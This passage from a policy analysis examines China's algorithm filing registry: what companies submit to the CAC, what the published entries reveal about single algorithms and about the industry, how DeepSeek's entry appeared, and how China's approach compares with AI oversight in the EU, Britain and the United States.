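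The problem persisted, and after four years of filings regulators still needed a separate instrument to tell platforms directly what to stop doing. In January 2026 they turned to the trial "negative list". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026) classes the list as competition policy and reports that the CAC held a meeting in February to advance the trial and released first results on 8 May. Officials may have drawn on the filings to write the list, but no published evidence shows that they did.

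### China beside the EU, Britain and the United States in 2026

When Sheehan and Du wrote in 2022, few governments had any routine for examining private companies' AI systems. The comparison looks different now.

The European Union has caught up with China in legal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and many other products), evaluate and restrict the models, and fine the companies. These powers have a firmer legal basis than the testing in China's large-model filing. But the Commission has held them for only four months, while the CAC has been vetting generative AI models for three years.

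Britain's strength is the technical staff of its AI Security Institute, who test leading models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, with the developers' cooperation. The institute cannot block a release or compel a company to take part, so it has much less power than the CAC, but it examines risks that seem to be a lower priority in Chinese testing.

The United States chose a voluntary system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government testing of powerful new models thirty days before their public release. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, yet NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that it builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system, the same word Sheehan used about China. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue a directive to Anthropic aimed at foreign nationals (Graylin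 and Rosenwasser, 2026), so the US government evidently did not need a registry to intervene against a leading developer.

Chinese regulators still have more compulsory contact with AI companies, and more regular contact, than their counterparts elsewhere. CAC officials and their contractors have dealt with the makers of nearly a thousand generative AI services, many of them small companies that British and American testers would have no reason to examine. This experience probably makes the CAC more practised than its counterparts at running a mass filing system and policing what chatbots say. It gives no comparable reason to think the CAC is better at finding out what the most capable models can do.

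## What the registry reveals, and to whom

Companies give the CAC far more information than it publishes. Readers can learn little about any single algorithm from the published entries, although they can learn something about the industry from thousands of entries together. Early press coverage often failed to distinguish between what companies file, what the public can learn about one algorithm, and what the public can learn about the industry.

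### What companies give the state

On 12 August 2022 the CAC published its first list of thirty filed algorithms, and some headlines in the following days implied that companies had handed over the algorithms themselves. Liang (2022), in *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*, reported for the BBC that the companies had shared "details". Computing's headline, *Chinese tech giants share algorithms with the Government*, left out that qualification, as did Modern Ghana's, *Chinese tech giants submit 'top secret' algorithms to Beijing regulator*, which also described the algorithms as "top secret".

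Other reporters were more careful. A Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral noted that the public list contained no code, and that outsiders did not know how much of its software each company had shown regulators in private. *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022) quoted Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese tech policy at the research firm Trivium China and called the CAC's access to code "a big question mark". The idea that companies had handed over code was therefore a guess about the unpublished part of the filing.

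The CAC had already released a user manual for the filing system online in February 2022, and Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* went through it field by field. The company first enters its registration details and monthly active users, then describes each function of the product in fewer than 500 characters. It also enters the algorithm's version and launch date, and uploads a self-assessment and proposed public text of up to 20 megabytes each. The "detailed attributes" page has a 200-character field for describing the algorithm and a question about whether the input includes biometric or identity data.

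Sheehan and Du read the same manual and reported that companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset used in training and say where the data came from. Pekingnology says companies could leave the whole training-data section blank. If so, the disclosure is much weaker than Sheehan and Du's account suggests. The screenshots in the manual leave out the pages on the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks, so neither Sheehan and Du nor Pekingnology could establish what companies must write there.

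Neither reading found a field for source code. Sheehan and Du concluded that the government does not appear to get direct access to the algorithms or their code, and said further reporting supported this. A later guide on the Guangzhou government's website, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, fits their conclusion. The main documents it lists for an algorithm filing are the self-assessment, the public text, a letter of commitment, and a statement of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm security.

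Zhai Wei, a competition law specialist in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that companies' submissions were much more detailed than the public list and contained business secrets. Zhai added that the CAC asked only for basic information at that stage but might seek more when investigating a suspected violation. So the filing procedure does not appear to require code, but we can't tell from this whether inspectors have ever obtained code by other means.

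It's also unclear how much code would help. Sheehan and Du note that even developers struggle to explain why a deep-learning system makes a particular recommendation. Under the Guangzhou guide, providers of large models are asked to give officials test accounts both with and without the provider's extra moderation. These may be more useful than code, because officials could compare the model's own answers with the ones users would see.

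### What anyone can read about one algorithm

The CAC's published lists give each algorithm's name, category, company, product, main purpose and filing number. The company also writes a short public text about the algorithm. According to the Guangzhou guide, this text covers the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, where the company uses it and what it is for. Sheehan and Du found that in the first batch these texts usually filled a single page.

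The first thirty filings covered different kinds of software. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, said it recommends products based on users' digital footprints and past searches, and the delivery company Meituan said it assigns orders according to riders' free time and routes. Computing reported that Baidu filed an algorithm that flags risky posts on its news, encyclopedia and forum pages to help staff decide what to delete. A reader could learn from this that Baidu had automated part of its content control, but not which posts the software flags.

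The filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, looks more precise because it gives a formula. As Sheehan and Du report it, Weibo adds three kinds of popularity and multiplies the total by a coefficient:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Suppose topic A scores 60 for searches, 20 for discussion and 20 for dissemination, and topic B scores 30, 30 and 20. Their totals are 100 and 80 before Weibo multiplies each by a coefficient. If A's coefficient is 1 and B's is 1.2, A leads by 100 to 96. If B's is 1.3 instead, B leads by 104 to 100. The formula doesn't specify how Weibo calculates the coefficient, so a reader who had all three popularity scores for each topic still couldn't tell which should rank higher. It also doesn't specify how Weibo measures popularity or over what period.

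The formula also has no term for human intervention, although Weibo's content-control duties could cause a topic to rise or disappear. The formula wouldn't help an outsider catch Weibo manipulating the list, either. Sheehan and Du say that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

Douyin's public text, which Pekingnology translated, tells users more about the design of the feed. It says that the app uses device, location and behavioural data to estimate how likely a user is to interact with a video, then sorts and spreads out the results. The app also applies unspecified "intervention". To avoid trapping users in an "information cocoon", it mixes in some categories they rarely watch and adds a random item each time. But the text doesn't say how much unfamiliar material users get, how heavily a "like" counts compared with watch time, or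 who intervenes and why. Schaefer's judgment that the published data looked surface-level, which Computing quotes from the BBC, seems fair even for this fuller entry.

Entries were also awkward to find. In December 2025, Pi and colleagues found no dedicated website for searching the filings, so researchers had to download batches of Word documents and combine them. In November 2026, the CAC opened a website where the public can search by company name, filing name or filing number. This makes it easier to check whether a company has filed for a particular app, but the CAC did not announce any fuller descriptions of the algorithms.

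### What the whole list shows about the industry

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 public entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations by November 2025. The registry began with recommendation algorithms, but about 87 percent of these entries concerned generative AI. Services offered to users made up 67.3 percent of all entries, and technology supplied to other businesses another 20 percent. The remaining entries, roughly 740, covered all other algorithms, including those for video feeds, search, ranking and delivery dispatch.

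About 76 percent of the organisations had only one entry. The five with the most entries were Tencent (33), ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), the AI company SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing, a Microsoft spin-off (14). Together they held 105 entries, or 1.8 percent of the total.

This figure doesn't measure the big companies' share of the market, because Douyin's main feed and a chatbot with a few hundred users can each count as one entry. Pi and colleagues infer that most of the organisations are small, but a large company with one relevant product would also have a single entry. The filing form includes a field for monthly active users, which would help to separate the two cases, but the published lists omit that figure, so only the CAC can use it to rank the entries by reach.

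The result also depends on what counts as one company. In April 2025, for Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Schaefer combined the CAC's lists of deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI services into a downloadable spreadsheet of 3,739 records under 2,353 company names. Schaefer grouped subsidiaries with their parents, which put Alibaba and its affiliate Ant first with 66 records, followed by Tencent with 52. Alibaba does not appear in Pi and colleagues' top five, probably because its logistics, shopping, delivery and office-software businesses file under their own names. The five largest groups in Schaefer's table hold 207 records, about 5.5 percent of the total. The two datasets cover different lists and dates, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

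Schaefer's data is more useful for showing who files. About 22 percent of the records belonged to organisations with some tie to the state, though Schaefer warns that this estimate came from bulk database searches and includes companies with only a small state shareholding. Only 13 foreign multinationals appeared, with 19 records between them. Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, analysed more than 6,000 generative AI records up to November 2025. It likewise found that private companies dominated both model development and deployment, which Qian uses to argue against the idea of a centrally directed Chinese AI race. The evidence supports a large private role in public-facing products, but it can't show how much the state directs those companies behind the scenes.

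Regional counts call for more caution because some filings may reflect where subsidies are available. Qian found that five provinces and cities accounted for over 80 percent of model development and deployment. Many local governments pay companies to file, typically with one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, and some cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. According to Pi and colleagues, a company in Shenzhen can receive up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the Provisions' largest fine for failing to file.

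### Is it a list of every generative AI tool?

The CAC's lists of generative AI tools released in China are unusually broad, but "comprehensive" is too strong a word for them. Trivium China calls the records "a comprehensive open list". Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, which relies on Schaefer's spreadsheet, goes further and describes the world's only comprehensive public registry of such tools.

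The CAC publishes only accepted filings, so the public registry omits products that were never filed or are still awaiting acceptance, which usually takes two to five months. Qian adds that the system does not cover companies' internal tools, military research or services offered only abroad.

Even a listed model may have changed a great deal since its developer filed. Qian found that entries generally track model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry. Few developers filed updates. The lists therefore miss much of the competition among leading developers, who improve existing models more often than they launch new families.

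Other problems make the total too high. One product may have several entries, as Baidu's ERNIE does, and Schaefer thinks the spreadsheet contains a few duplicates. It also describes all 3,739 tools as operating in China, but an accepted filing does not prove that a service is still running.

Secondary users of the registry data can add their own errors. Gradient Flow states that more than half of the registered tools are foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Schaefer's category was much wider, combining 939 "general-purpose" tools with 1,114 "multimedia" tools, including face-swapping and noise-reduction apps. Schaefer used DeepSeek's model to sort the records by sector and checked a sample of 500. Schaefer also suspected that most of the 971 records that mention a "large model" were for lightly modified copies of well-known models. The sectors and the level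 of technical ambition are largely interpretations of very short entries.

The lists are a broad, slightly delayed record of accepted filings for public-facing generative AI in China. This is still more information than outsiders can get in most places. Pi and colleagues found no register of private companies' AI systems in Europe, although the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems.

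### What could a reader have learned from DeepSeek's entry?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised many foreign observers in January 2025 with a model that rivalled leading Western ones. Pi and colleagues report that DeepSeek's first registry entry had appeared seven months earlier, in the CAC's June 2024 batch. That entry may look like a missed warning.

From the six published fields, a reader could have learned that a company called DeepSeek had an accepted filing for a generative algorithm, which product used it and roughly what it was for. The fields do not include test results, model size, training cost or computing power. The June entry also could not have described the performance of R1, the model that made the company famous, because R1 came out the following January.

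DeepSeek's entry would not have stood out either. Schaefer's dataset has three records for DeepSeek and 66 for Alibaba, so anyone who ranked companies by number of filings would have put DeepSeek near the bottom. (Pi and colleagues count two, probably because Schaefer also included the separate large-model list, on which DeepSeek appears according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).) Schaefer suggests looking instead for companies that supply their technology to other businesses, since they are more likely to do advanced work. In April 2025, that filter still left 1,104 records from about 650 companies.

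The entry would have been most useful to someone already following DeepSeek, as a sign that the company was bringing a product to the Chinese public. A reader would have needed technical papers, tests of its models or knowledge of its staff to pick it out as a future leader. Schaefer thought in 2025 that another DeepSeek might be hidden among the filings, which is plausible, but the filings give little help in finding it.

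### The British register

Britain's register gives readers much more information about each algorithm than China's does, but it covers public bodies instead of private companies. It became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Pi and colleagues counted roughly eighty records by 2025. Departments complete a short summary and a longer account of each tool's purpose, workings and effects, and the government now publishes both by default. Readers can search by organisation, function or stage of use.

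One of the records covers a tool that the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces in England designed to grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The record describes the data behind the tool and lists 46 risk factors. An outsider could use that list to question whether a particular factor is fair or relevant, which they cannot do with Weibo's formula.

But no outside body checks the British records, and a department faces no formal penalty for leaving one incomplete. In the police record, published in 2022, the forces promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or said what had happened to the tool. Pi and colleagues learned from an Amnesty International UK report that the project was on hold.
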